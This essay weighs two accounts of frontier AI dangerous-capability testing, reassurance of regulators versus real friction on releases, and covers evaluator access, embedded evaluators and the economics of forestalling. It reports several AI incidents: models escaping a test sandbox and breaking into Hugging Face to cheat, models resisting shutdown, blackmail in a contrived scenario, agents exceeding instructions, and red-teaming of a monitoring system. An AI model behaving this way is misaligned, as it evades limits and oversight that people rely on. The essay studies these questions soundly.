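# Did dangerous capability testing mainly reassure regulators and ease frontier AI releases?

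## Capability tests, and two accounts of what they changed

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model could do, or help someone do, something that causes severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking computer systems. Since 2023 developers have run such tests on their frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability then available), usually before release. Private evaluators and government institutes have run them too. Critics hold that this testing made releases look acceptable and reduced the pressure on lawmakers. Defenders hold that it slowed some releases, made others more expensive, and gave governments evidence they would not otherwise have had.

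*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) was an early statement of the purpose of dangerous capability testing. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies whose models the tests would cover. They were concerned with harms such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine abilities that could contribute to such harm, including models' abilities to break into computer systems, acquire weapons, manipulate people and copy themselves to other machines. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, supposing that someone misused it or that it acted against its developers' intentions. They proposed separate tests for whether a model is inclined to do harm.

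### How a test works

Testers cannot stage a disaster to see whether the model helps, so they have to work indirectly. An invented case shows the steps.

Suppose a bank worries that a chatbot could teach an untrained person to break into its vault. The testers cannot send amateurs to rob the bank, so they pick a stand-in for this threat, called a proxy task, such as opening a practice lock within an hour. They recruit forty people who have never picked a lock and give them all a web browser, but give only twenty of them the chatbot. Say five people open the lock without the chatbot and eleven open it with the chatbot. Researchers call the difference uplift, meaning what people achieve with the model beyond what they could achieve without it. Someone must then judge what six extra open practice locks imply about a vault with a thicker door, an alarm and a guard, because this cannot be calculated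 from the test score.

Many real tests are cheaper than this and use no volunteers. The testers give the model questions or tasks and mark its answers, which makes the test a less direct proxy for the danger.

The choice of proxy can greatly change how worried a minister would be about AI models, as two biology results show. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes both in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, and AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage task.

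Musheno's definition is meant to close some of that gap. It counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Whether a capability is dangerous therefore depends on who is asking the model for help. A locksmith gains nothing from a chatbot's advice on locks, but that advice might be all a burglar still needs if he already has the guard's schedule and the alarm code. A good test would specify the person, the resources that person already has, the obstacle the model removes and the obstacles that remain. Plenty of tests fall short of this. The US government's testing center wrote in a post for NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it, that many AI evaluations do not specify precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid.

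Low scores are also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better at some tasks. Testers try to guard against such surprises by varying the prompts, giving the model tools, or training it further on the task. Even so, a test can provide much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

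### Abilities and safeguards

A safeguard is a measure that limits misuse or theft of a model, such as a filter on its outputs, restricted access or protection of the model's files. Testing what a model can do is different from testing whether its safeguards hold. In the bank's case, a capability test measures how much the chatbot can explain about locks without safeguards, while a safeguard test checks whether a stranger with clever enough prompts can get the version on sale to explain vault-breaking.

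Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that neither test means much alone. They worked through the four possible combinations:

| Dangerous ability, with safeguards off? | Refuses dangerous requests, with safeguards on? | What follows, for Bowen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Probably safe to release, even as files that anyone can download |
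| No | No | Perhaps safe to release, but the next, more capable model needs better safeguards |
| Yes | Yes | Perhaps safe to offer through the company's own servers, with restrictions; unsafe to hand out the files |
| Yes | No | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve |

The third row is the difficult case because a model in that position is only as safe as its safeguards. Tests can find weaknesses in those safeguards but cannot show that none are left, because users keep inventing new ways around refusals. A thief who copied the model's files could bypass the refusals altogether.

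Readers could rarely tell from company reports of the period which row applied. Bowen and colleagues found that, by early 2025, Google had reported dangerous capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards on, while Anthropic had reported them for a version of Claude that seldom refused but not for the version on sale. OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for its o1 model. Outside testers mostly examined the finished product, possibly because the companies gave them nothing else.

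### Who tests, and when

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They know their models best and can examine them more deeply than outsiders can. Organizations outside the developer, called external evaluators, also test the models. The best-known private ones are METR and Apollo Research. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release in 2023.

Government institutes are also external evaluators. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Most writing about its work predates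 the latest change and uses CAISI.

In Shevlane and colleagues' scheme, testing begins before the model exists. Developers study smaller models for early warnings, test the new model at intervals during training and again before release, and keep testing afterwards, because users discover new uses and developers keep updating the product. People argue most about the test between the end of training and the public launch. By then the company has paid for training and probably has a launch date in mind. Shevlane and colleagues saw this problem and advised developers not to promise customers or investors a fixed date. They also suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum testing period before release.

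The public usually learns the results from a system card, a report the developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. These reports vary a good deal in quality, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes their adoption as uneven. Meta disclosed the results of Llama 3.1's tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in a single sentence, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published no safety evaluation with its V3 model, according to Bowen and colleagues.

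The testing itself can also go wrong. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

### Three decisions that a result can feed

The most obvious decision is whether to release the model. A developer that dislikes a result can cancel or postpone the launch, or release the model to a small group first and widen access as evidence accumulates. It can also launch on schedule, since in most places and for most of this period no law prevented this.

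Test results can also determine which safeguards the model gets. Since 2023 several developers have published scaling policies, also called frontier safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds in advance, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards must be in place. The first version of OpenAI's policy, from December 2023, graded each type of risk on a scale. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards on, and would continue developing it only if it scored "high" or lower. One way for a model to reach "high" for weapons was to provide "meaningfully improved assistance" that let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat.

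The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a response to a government request for comment, objects that reasonable people will disagree about what counts as meaningful improvement. Under a voluntary policy, someone who works for the company that wants to sell the model settles that disagreement.

The remaining decision is whether to legislate, and governments can use test results to make it. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that governments require outside audits of highly capable models and take the tests into account in rules on deployment. But a government can also conclude from a testing program that companies are managing the risks themselves, and accept promises instead of legislating. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their systems internally and with independent experts, according to the law firm summary Akin Gump's *White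 House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). The federal government was still accepting promises more than three years later. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the accord that six companies signed in September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments.

Forestalling means preventing a law by taking voluntary action first. It differs from federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. A company that dislikes state regulation may hope for both.

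### The reassurance account and the friction account

According to the reassurance account, testing mainly legitimized releases and headed off stronger regulation. The bluntest version is *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The essay argues that tests are useful only where a law forbids the release of dangerous models, that no such law exists, and that testing has drawn talent and money away from the effort to pass one. Worse, it argues, testing has left the public to prove that a model is dangerous when the company should have to prove that it is safe. The Federation of American Scientists holds a much milder version, supporting scaling policies but conceding that they might make government action seem less urgent. If the reassurance account is right, then without testing, the people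 now employed as evaluators would have been warning the public and lobbying for binding rules, and companies would have found it harder to present each launch as responsible.

According to the friction account, testing delayed releases, restricted them or raised their cost, and gave outsiders shared evidence. People who do this work or sympathize with it tend to hold some form of this view, and several of them commented on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*. One wrote that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting laws passed, citing the European Union's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. Another pointed out that a legislature can act more easily when competent testers already exist, since the law then only has to require cooperation with them. On this account, without testing, companies would have released the same models sooner and with weaker safeguards, and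 lawmakers would have had little to go on except the developers' word and no working method to write into a statute.

Both accounts can be partly true, although people tend to treat them as rivals. Testing's effect on releases is a separate question from its effect on law. Suppose a company gets a bad result, holds its model back for six weeks, adds filters, and then tells a legislature that the episode proves no law is necessary. Testing would have slowed the release, as the friction account holds, while also being used to reassure legislators, as the reassurance account holds. The reverse is also possible, since tests that never delayed a launch could still have supplied the evidence for a statute.

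Each account also depends on how events would have differed without the testing. Whatever the tests found, a launch can be delayed because the product was not ready, and a bill can fail because an industry lobbied against it.

### Timeline

- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4 after outside experts have tested it.
- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments on testing to the White House.
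- **September 2023:** Anthropic publishes its first scaling policy.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit and launches its AI Safety Institute.
- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier model safety.
- **May 2025:** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against weapons misuse.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law.
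- **April 2026:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- **November 2026:** CAISSI seeks comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

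## How testing could reassure regulators, and the replies

The reassurance account combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Most appear in the ControlAI adviser's essay of March 2026. Its comment thread is nearly as useful as the essay, because people sympathetic to evaluators answered it point by point, and several readers who liked its conclusion criticized its evidence. Economists had studied another mechanism, forestalling, long before chatbot testing began.

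### Tests without a law behind them

The adviser started with a document in which Apollo Research explained how its testing was supposed to reduce risk. Apollo assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and action when an audit found something worrying. The adviser answered that no such regulations exist. Without them, an evaluator could report a dangerous capability but could not stop the developer from releasing the model, much like a building inspector in a town without a building code.

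Commenters replied that the laws do exist, in Texas and South Korea as well as in the European Union, New York and California. One cited the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for external evaluation of systemic risks. These examples are strong evidence against the adviser's claim about audits but weaker evidence against the one about action, because a law can require a company to test its model and report the results without letting anyone stop the launch.

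The better reply was that voluntary testing gives legislators a working procedure they can require by law. A commenter noted that without one, legislators could still create a broad agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and let it devise the procedure later, but this would take more political will and might produce a slow agency that achieves little. This reply is a reasonable defense of what evaluators did in 2023. It gets weaker each year that no law requires anyone to act on the results, since otherwise it would excuse voluntary testing forever.

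The procedure is also less developed than this defense suggests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. Cotra was writing about loss of control, where testers have to measure a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. For that risk, at least, legislators could wait a long time for evaluators to settle their methods.

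One commenter said evaluators helped to pass the existing laws, without naming a test result that had changed a vote. The claim is plausible, but the thread contains no evidence for it.

The adviser also believed that external evaluation had never blocked, postponed or constrained a model before deployment. That claim doesn't cover cases where a developer's own tests led to restrictions. There was already a possible example in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Nor does it cover quiet influence. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found new vulnerabilities. If OpenAI fixes them, it will have taken on extra work because of outsiders, without being forced to.

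The essay also predates April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. METR had tested the model in advance, focusing on whether it could automate AI research. *METR*, a summary page, reports that the model rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine learning task, but judged ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Those findings were not an obvious reason to withhold the model, so the most dramatic restriction of the period may not contradict the adviser's claim about external evaluators.

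Later events in 2026 also support the adviser. Cotra noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and they did so after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. External tests could hardly have given that warning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before launch, whereas incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. A regulator reassured by a launch test would have been relying on evidence from the wrong stage. METR, itself an evaluator, had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that pre-release testing is not an adequate framework for managing the risk.

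### Who has to prove what

The adviser would put the burden of proof on companies because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Who carries that burden matters because passing a test is only weak evidence of safety. The evaluator AISI itself describes its tests as less than comprehensive and does not aim to call any system "safe".

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the burden of proof. Suppose that 20% of new models of some type have a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it 70% of the time and never gives a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, the 80 without the ability pass, and so do 6 of the 20 that have it. So 6 of the 86 models that pass, or about 7%, are dangerous.

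Whether a company can release a model that has passed a dangerous capability test depends on who has to prove what. If the public has to prove that the model is dangerous, the company can release it, because nobody has found anything. The company cannot release it on the same evidence if it has to prove that the chance of danger is below 1%.

Some reassurance is justified here, since the risk has fallen from 20% to 7%. But a minister who hears that the model passed would be wrong to treat 7% as zero. One commenter worried that people who know little about AI could be told that a particular model cannot yet cause a particular catastrophe, which may be accurate, and become more complacent than they would want to be in hindsight.

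The main reply was that evaluators did not put the burden of proof on the public. The public already bore it in common-law countries, where people who want an activity regulated have to persuade legislators to regulate it. This seems right, since companies would still have been free to release their models if every evaluator had closed in 2023. That leaves the adviser with a weaker complaint, that clean test results might make legislators harder to persuade.

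The same commenter offered American drug law as a precedent for shifting the burden of proof gradually. Companies could once sell almost any medicine without proving that it was safe or effective. Congress began requiring evidence of safety before sale in 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than a hundred people, and added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The commenter concluded that early, weak rules lay the groundwork for strong ones. That is fair, but each of these laws followed a disaster, so the precedent is less encouraging for anyone hoping that testing will bring about regulation before one happens.

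Some recent work by evaluators does put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that the risks from its models are low, and METR reviews the arguments. In a review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR only had to show that Anthropic's argument had gaps, not that the model was dangerous, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. An adviser to ControlAI would presumably reply that the only consequence of failing to prove safety was having to revise a report.

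### Talent, money and attention

Testing has surely crowded out some campaigning for a law, as the adviser claims. The essay describes testing as the leading project for people in AI safety who want to combine technical work with policy, and as comfortable for employees and funders who fear extinction but would rather not say so publicly. As evidence of this silence, the adviser reports that a search for the word "extinction" found no results on AISI's website, two on METR's and one on Apollo's.

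The sums are large for a small field. METR reported in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. But whether that money crowds out other work depends on where it would have gone otherwise, which nobody knows. A donor who likes measurement may not want to fund lobbying, and a machine learning engineer may not be good at talking to senators. The adviser also has an interest in the answer, since the essay ends by recommending ControlAI as a better use of the money.

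Testing can also supply campaigners with material. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about the Hugging Face incident and similar risks across the industry. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified to the Senate about misaligned AI. In 2024, METR also commented on a proposed federal rule that would have required developers to report on their models. A word search for "extinction" misses both the testimony and METR's comments.

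Even ControlAI uses test results. The adviser wrote that the group now rarely cites the evaluation organizations. It prefers to cite an experiment by the nonprofit Palisade in which models resisted being shut down, and Anthropic's finding that models would resort to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Both are tests of how models behave, and a developer ran one of them. So the adviser may mainly object to one kind of testing, in which an evaluator works privately with a company and publishes something cautious. One commenter said roughly this, arguing that funders should have given the money to Palisade and similar groups.

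### What evaluators may see and say

The adviser's last objection is that evaluators depend on developers for access. The developer decides whether and when an evaluator gets a model, and what the confidentiality agreement says. The adviser quoted an interview in which METR's chief executive said its early work did not amount to meaningful oversight, partly because METR had no formal authorization to alert anyone if it found something alarming. Unnamed insiders told the adviser that evaluators who criticized a company in public would lose their access. If that is right, regulators could easily mistake an evaluator's silence for approval.

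*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access to models into three levels. At AL1, the evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, but learns very little else about it. AL2 adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. At AL3, the evaluator can inspect the internals fully, train the model further and see comprehensive documentation.

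The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues proposed AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for significant jumps in ability. They thought AL3 might suit drastic changes in ability or cases where the decision to deploy depends on the results.

In practice, evaluators could mostly only send prompts and read the answers. They had limited information, which they often could not verify, and days rather than weeks to test. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These limits make tests more likely to miss dangerous abilities (false negatives). In the invented example above, poor access would lower the 70% detection rate. At 40%, 12 of the 20 dangerous models would pass and make up 13% of all the models that passed, but a pass would look the same to the public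 as it did at 70%.

Companies have reasons to limit outside testers' access. Deep access could expose trade secrets or help an attacker get around the safeguards, supervising outsiders takes staff time, and a long test can interfere with a launch date. Charnock and colleagues think other industries have mostly solved these problems, for example by giving auditors temporary accounts and a dedicated contact.

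#### The embedded evaluators of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR as the first team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar pledge, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of models).

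The published terms differ a good deal. The terms for METR at Anthropic come from the company's announcement, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) quoted it for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* each describe their own organization's arrangement.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Limits on publication |
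|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
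| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff it sends. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will read the results on internal models, although the public will not.

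Transluce said that its access was not "employee-like". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but concluded that the program fell short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also thought that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them.

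Evaluators evidently can disagree with a developer and keep their access, which is evidence against what the adviser's insiders said. Apollo was able to complain in public, and METR criticized Anthropic's February Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

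However, the published criticism may not be all the criticism there was. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different part of the same report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, but outsiders cannot count the reviews a company has vetoed or know what evaluators left out because a veto was possible. Anthropic therefore made a real concession when it gave up the veto in October.

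Redaction mattered more. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that disclosing the passages would harm Anthropic somewhat and that the public would learn little from them. But in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

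This case is difficult because Anthropic's reason is good. Evidence about how fast AI is accelerating research also shows how to accelerate it. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But a legislator who reads the assessment gets METR's judgment without most of the grounds for it, and has to decide whether to trust METR. Cotra had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgment.

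SE Gyges (2026) says in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the legislator should not trust METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Commenters on the adviser's essay had already argued over this. Some said that expertise is scarce, that financial regulators also hire from banks, and that critics should look at evaluators' decisions rather than who they used to live with. Others wanted at least a few competent evaluators from outside the social circle.

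The comparison with banks holds up less well for authority than for friendship. Bank examiners have a legal right to be in the building, so the bank cannot make them leave. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and Gyges stresses that Anthropic can withdraw the invitation. Withdrawing it would be embarrassing, which gives METR some protection, but much less than a statute would.

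Nobody has settled who should pay for this either. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Under that partnership, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's business includes helping companies and governments adopt AI, so a discouraging evaluation might not be in its interest.

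### How a concession can forestall a law

Voluntary action can prevent a law even when nobody is misled. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) showed how this happens in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a paper about companies that cut pollution before any law required it.

Their model has three steps. First, companies choose how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees this and decides whether to organize for a law, which takes time and money because someone has to find allies, hire lobbyists and follow the bill for years. If the public organizes, the two sides fight over how strict the law will be. Because the companies move first and can anticipate the later steps, they may clean up just enough to keep the public from organizing.

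Suppose that a strict law on frontier AI would be worth 100 units to the public, that organizing for it would take effort worth 60, and, for simplicity, that organizing always succeeds. If the companies concede nothing, the public organizes and ends up with 100 − 60 = 40.

Now the companies offer voluntary testing worth 45 to the public. The law would still bring the public up to 100, but that is a gain of only 55, less than the 60 a campaign would cost. The campaign never starts, so the companies avoid the law, and the public is better off with 45 instead of 40.

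This result would hold with other numbers too, because a concession stops the campaign only if it is worth more than what the public would have gained from the law after paying for the campaign, which here is 40. Maxwell and colleagues likewise identified conditions under which voluntary action leaves everyone better off, counting the money both sides save by not fighting. Showing that testing forestalled a law therefore does not by itself show that testing did harm.

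The result reverses if the concession is worth less than it appears. Suppose the testing program appears to be worth 45 but is really worth 20, perhaps because the companies test diligently and then release the models regardless. The public still believes that a law would add only 55, so it does not organize, and it ends up with 20 instead of 40. If it had known the true value, it would have expected a law to add 80 and would have organized.

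| Situation | What the law seems to add | Cost of organizing | Does the public organize? | Public ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concession | 100 | 60 | Yes | 40 |
| Testing worth 45 | 55 | 60 | No | 45 |
| Testing that looks worth 45 but is worth 20 | 55 | 60 | No | 20 |
| Testing worth 20, and everyone knows it | 80 | 60 | Yes | 40 |
| Testing worth 45 that also makes organizing cheaper | 55 | 50 | Yes | 50 |
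| Testing worth 25 that also makes organizing dearer | 75 | 80 | No | 25 |

The last two rows add the arguments from the comment thread. If evaluators give legislators a working method and credible witnesses, the cost of organizing falls. At a cost of 50, the public organizes despite the concession and ends up with more than in any other row. If testing instead draws away the people who would have run the campaign, the cost rises. At a cost of 80, a concession of 25 is enough to prevent a law, and the public ends up with less than the 40 it would have had, although nobody has deceived it.

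The model assumes that the public values a company's concession correctly and that the company will not withdraw it once campaigners stop pressing. Neither assumption is safe with AI. Outsiders often cannot tell what a testing program is worth, because company test reports have tended to support weaker conclusions than readers might draw from them, and redactions of the kind METR described make this worse. A concession that a company can withdraw is also worth less than one it cannot, which was part of the dispute over scaling policies in 2023.

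Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in data on toxic chemical releases, which fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This is what one would expect if companies clean up when a campaign seems likely. The embedded evaluators fit this pattern. As Syzov noted, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR when new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions were coming to light every week or two and calls for independent checks were growing. But a company genuinely alarmed by these incidents would also have invited evaluators in then, so the timing alone proves little about motives.

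### The chemical industry's precedent

The best-known evidence on whether such promises work comes from Responsible Care, a program that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1988. Four years earlier, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the industry feared what legislators might do. Members had to commit to principles and codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In its early years, the program had no outside verification and no serious penalty for ignoring the codes.

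In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic releases of members with those of nonmember chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can enjoy the reputation of membership without doing the work.

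This looks a lot like the row in the table where testing is worth 20 but appears to be worth 45, though the match is not perfect. Members and nonmembers were different kinds of company, so comparing them cannot show exactly how members would have behaved without the program. Responsible Care also did not prevent all new legislation, since Congress added rules on preventing chemical accidents to the Clean Air Act in 1990. AI developers have already gone further than the chemical industry did at first, by letting at least some outsiders in to check.

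King and Lenox could make their comparison only because Congress, also in response to Bhopal, had passed a law in 1986 requiring large plants to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not their owners belonged to any voluntary program. The researchers did not have to ask the trade association for access to the figures, and the association could not redact them.

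## Which observations could tell the accounts apart

King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside Responsible Care with companies outside it. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, and nearly all of them test. So anyone who claims to know what testing changed has to compare what has happened since 2023 with what they imagine would have happened without the tests.

James Fearon, in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, noted that political scientists routinely judge a causal claim by imagining a case without the cause, although it was unclear how sound the procedure was. People may imagine whatever suits them, producing what Jack Levy, in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, calls "counterfactuals of convenience". Levy recommends starting from a plausible and clearly specified world, and the phrase "without testing" does not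 specify one.

### Three versions of "without testing"

The phrase could mean at least three things. Under the no-test baseline, companies train and release the same models, but nobody checks them for dangerous abilities. Under the campaign baseline, the people who became evaluators instead spend those years using the same donors' money to campaign for a law. Under the government baseline, companies and nonprofits do no testing, but governments worry about the same dangers and build tests themselves.

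The choice can reverse the answer. In an invented example, a company gets a bad test result and launches its model six weeks late.

| Baseline | What would have happened without the company's test | Expected delay | Effect of the test on the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | The company launches on schedule | 0 weeks | 6 weeks later |
| Campaign for law | One chance in four of a licensing law, which would hold the model for 40 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 weeks sooner |
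| Government tests | A government test finds the same problem, and the company spends 4 weeks on it | 4 weeks | 2 weeks later |

Two people could agree on every fact about this launch and still disagree about whether testing slowed it, because they compare it with different baselines. Much of the real dispute seems to be of this kind. People who say that companies would have released the same models sooner without testing use the no-test baseline, while the ControlAI adviser uses the campaign baseline, so both could be right.

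The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A company deciding whether to run a test should compare it with not running one. A donor choosing between METR and ControlAI needs the campaign baseline, and a minister deciding whether to rely on voluntary testing needs the government baseline.

The baselines also differ in how much guesswork they require. The no-test baseline requires the least, because it removes one step and changes nothing else. The campaign baseline requires guessing whether the campaigners would have won, what their law would have required and whether anyone would have enforced it. *Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, a paper on statistical methods, contains a proof that conclusions can depend more on the choice of model the farther they lie from the data. Something similar is surely true of political counterfactuals.

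The government baseline falls somewhere in between. Britain launched its institute, AISI, in the same year that outsiders tested GPT-4, so governments might well have acted alone. But they would have needed people who knew how to test the models. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* cites the fact that AISI's chief technology officer had previously led OpenAI's governance team as evidence of a lack of independence. The hire also suggests that governments had few other places to recruit.

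Claims about releases are therefore easier to support than claims about law. For a single launch, it is usually enough to compare what happened with what would have happened without the test. A claim that testing prevented or produced a statute requires an account of what the campaigners and governments would have done otherwise, and it deserves less confidence.

### Clues inside a single case

Political scientists often explain a single event by process tracing, which means looking within the event for clues that favor one explanation over another. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) illustrates the method with a Sherlock Holmes story about the killing of John Straker, a racehorse trainer. Two of the tests it describes, both originally from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, are useful here.

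A hoop test checks for evidence that must be present for an explanation to survive. One suspect, Simpson, would be hard to accuse if he had carried nothing that could kill a man. He did carry a possible weapon, so he remains a suspect, but this does not prove that he is guilty.

A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would be surprising unless the explanation were true. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", someone drugged the stable boy by putting opium in his curried mutton. A maid had brought the dish from Straker's household, so the plot must have begun there. If Holmes had never learned where the dish came from, the household would still have been under suspicion.

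The friction account can hold for a given launch only if testers reported something before the company settled the date. If the first results arrived a week after the launch, they didn't delay it. A dated memo postponing the launch because of a test result would be strong evidence for the account. Testing can have headed off a particular bill only if the legislators knew about the testing when they dropped the bill. A private note in which one of them gave it as the reason would be strong evidence that it did.

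Andrew Bennett's *Process Tracing with Bayes* (2014) uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate "smoking gun" evidence. Suppose an explanation has a 40% chance of being true. An investigator would have a 20% chance of finding a certain piece of evidence if the explanation is true, and a 5% chance if it is false. Finding the evidence raises the explanation's probability to 73%, but failing to find it lowers the probability only to 36%. The size of the increase depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true divided by the chance if it is false. Here the ratio is 4. If it were 1, finding the evidence would leave the explanation's probability unchanged.

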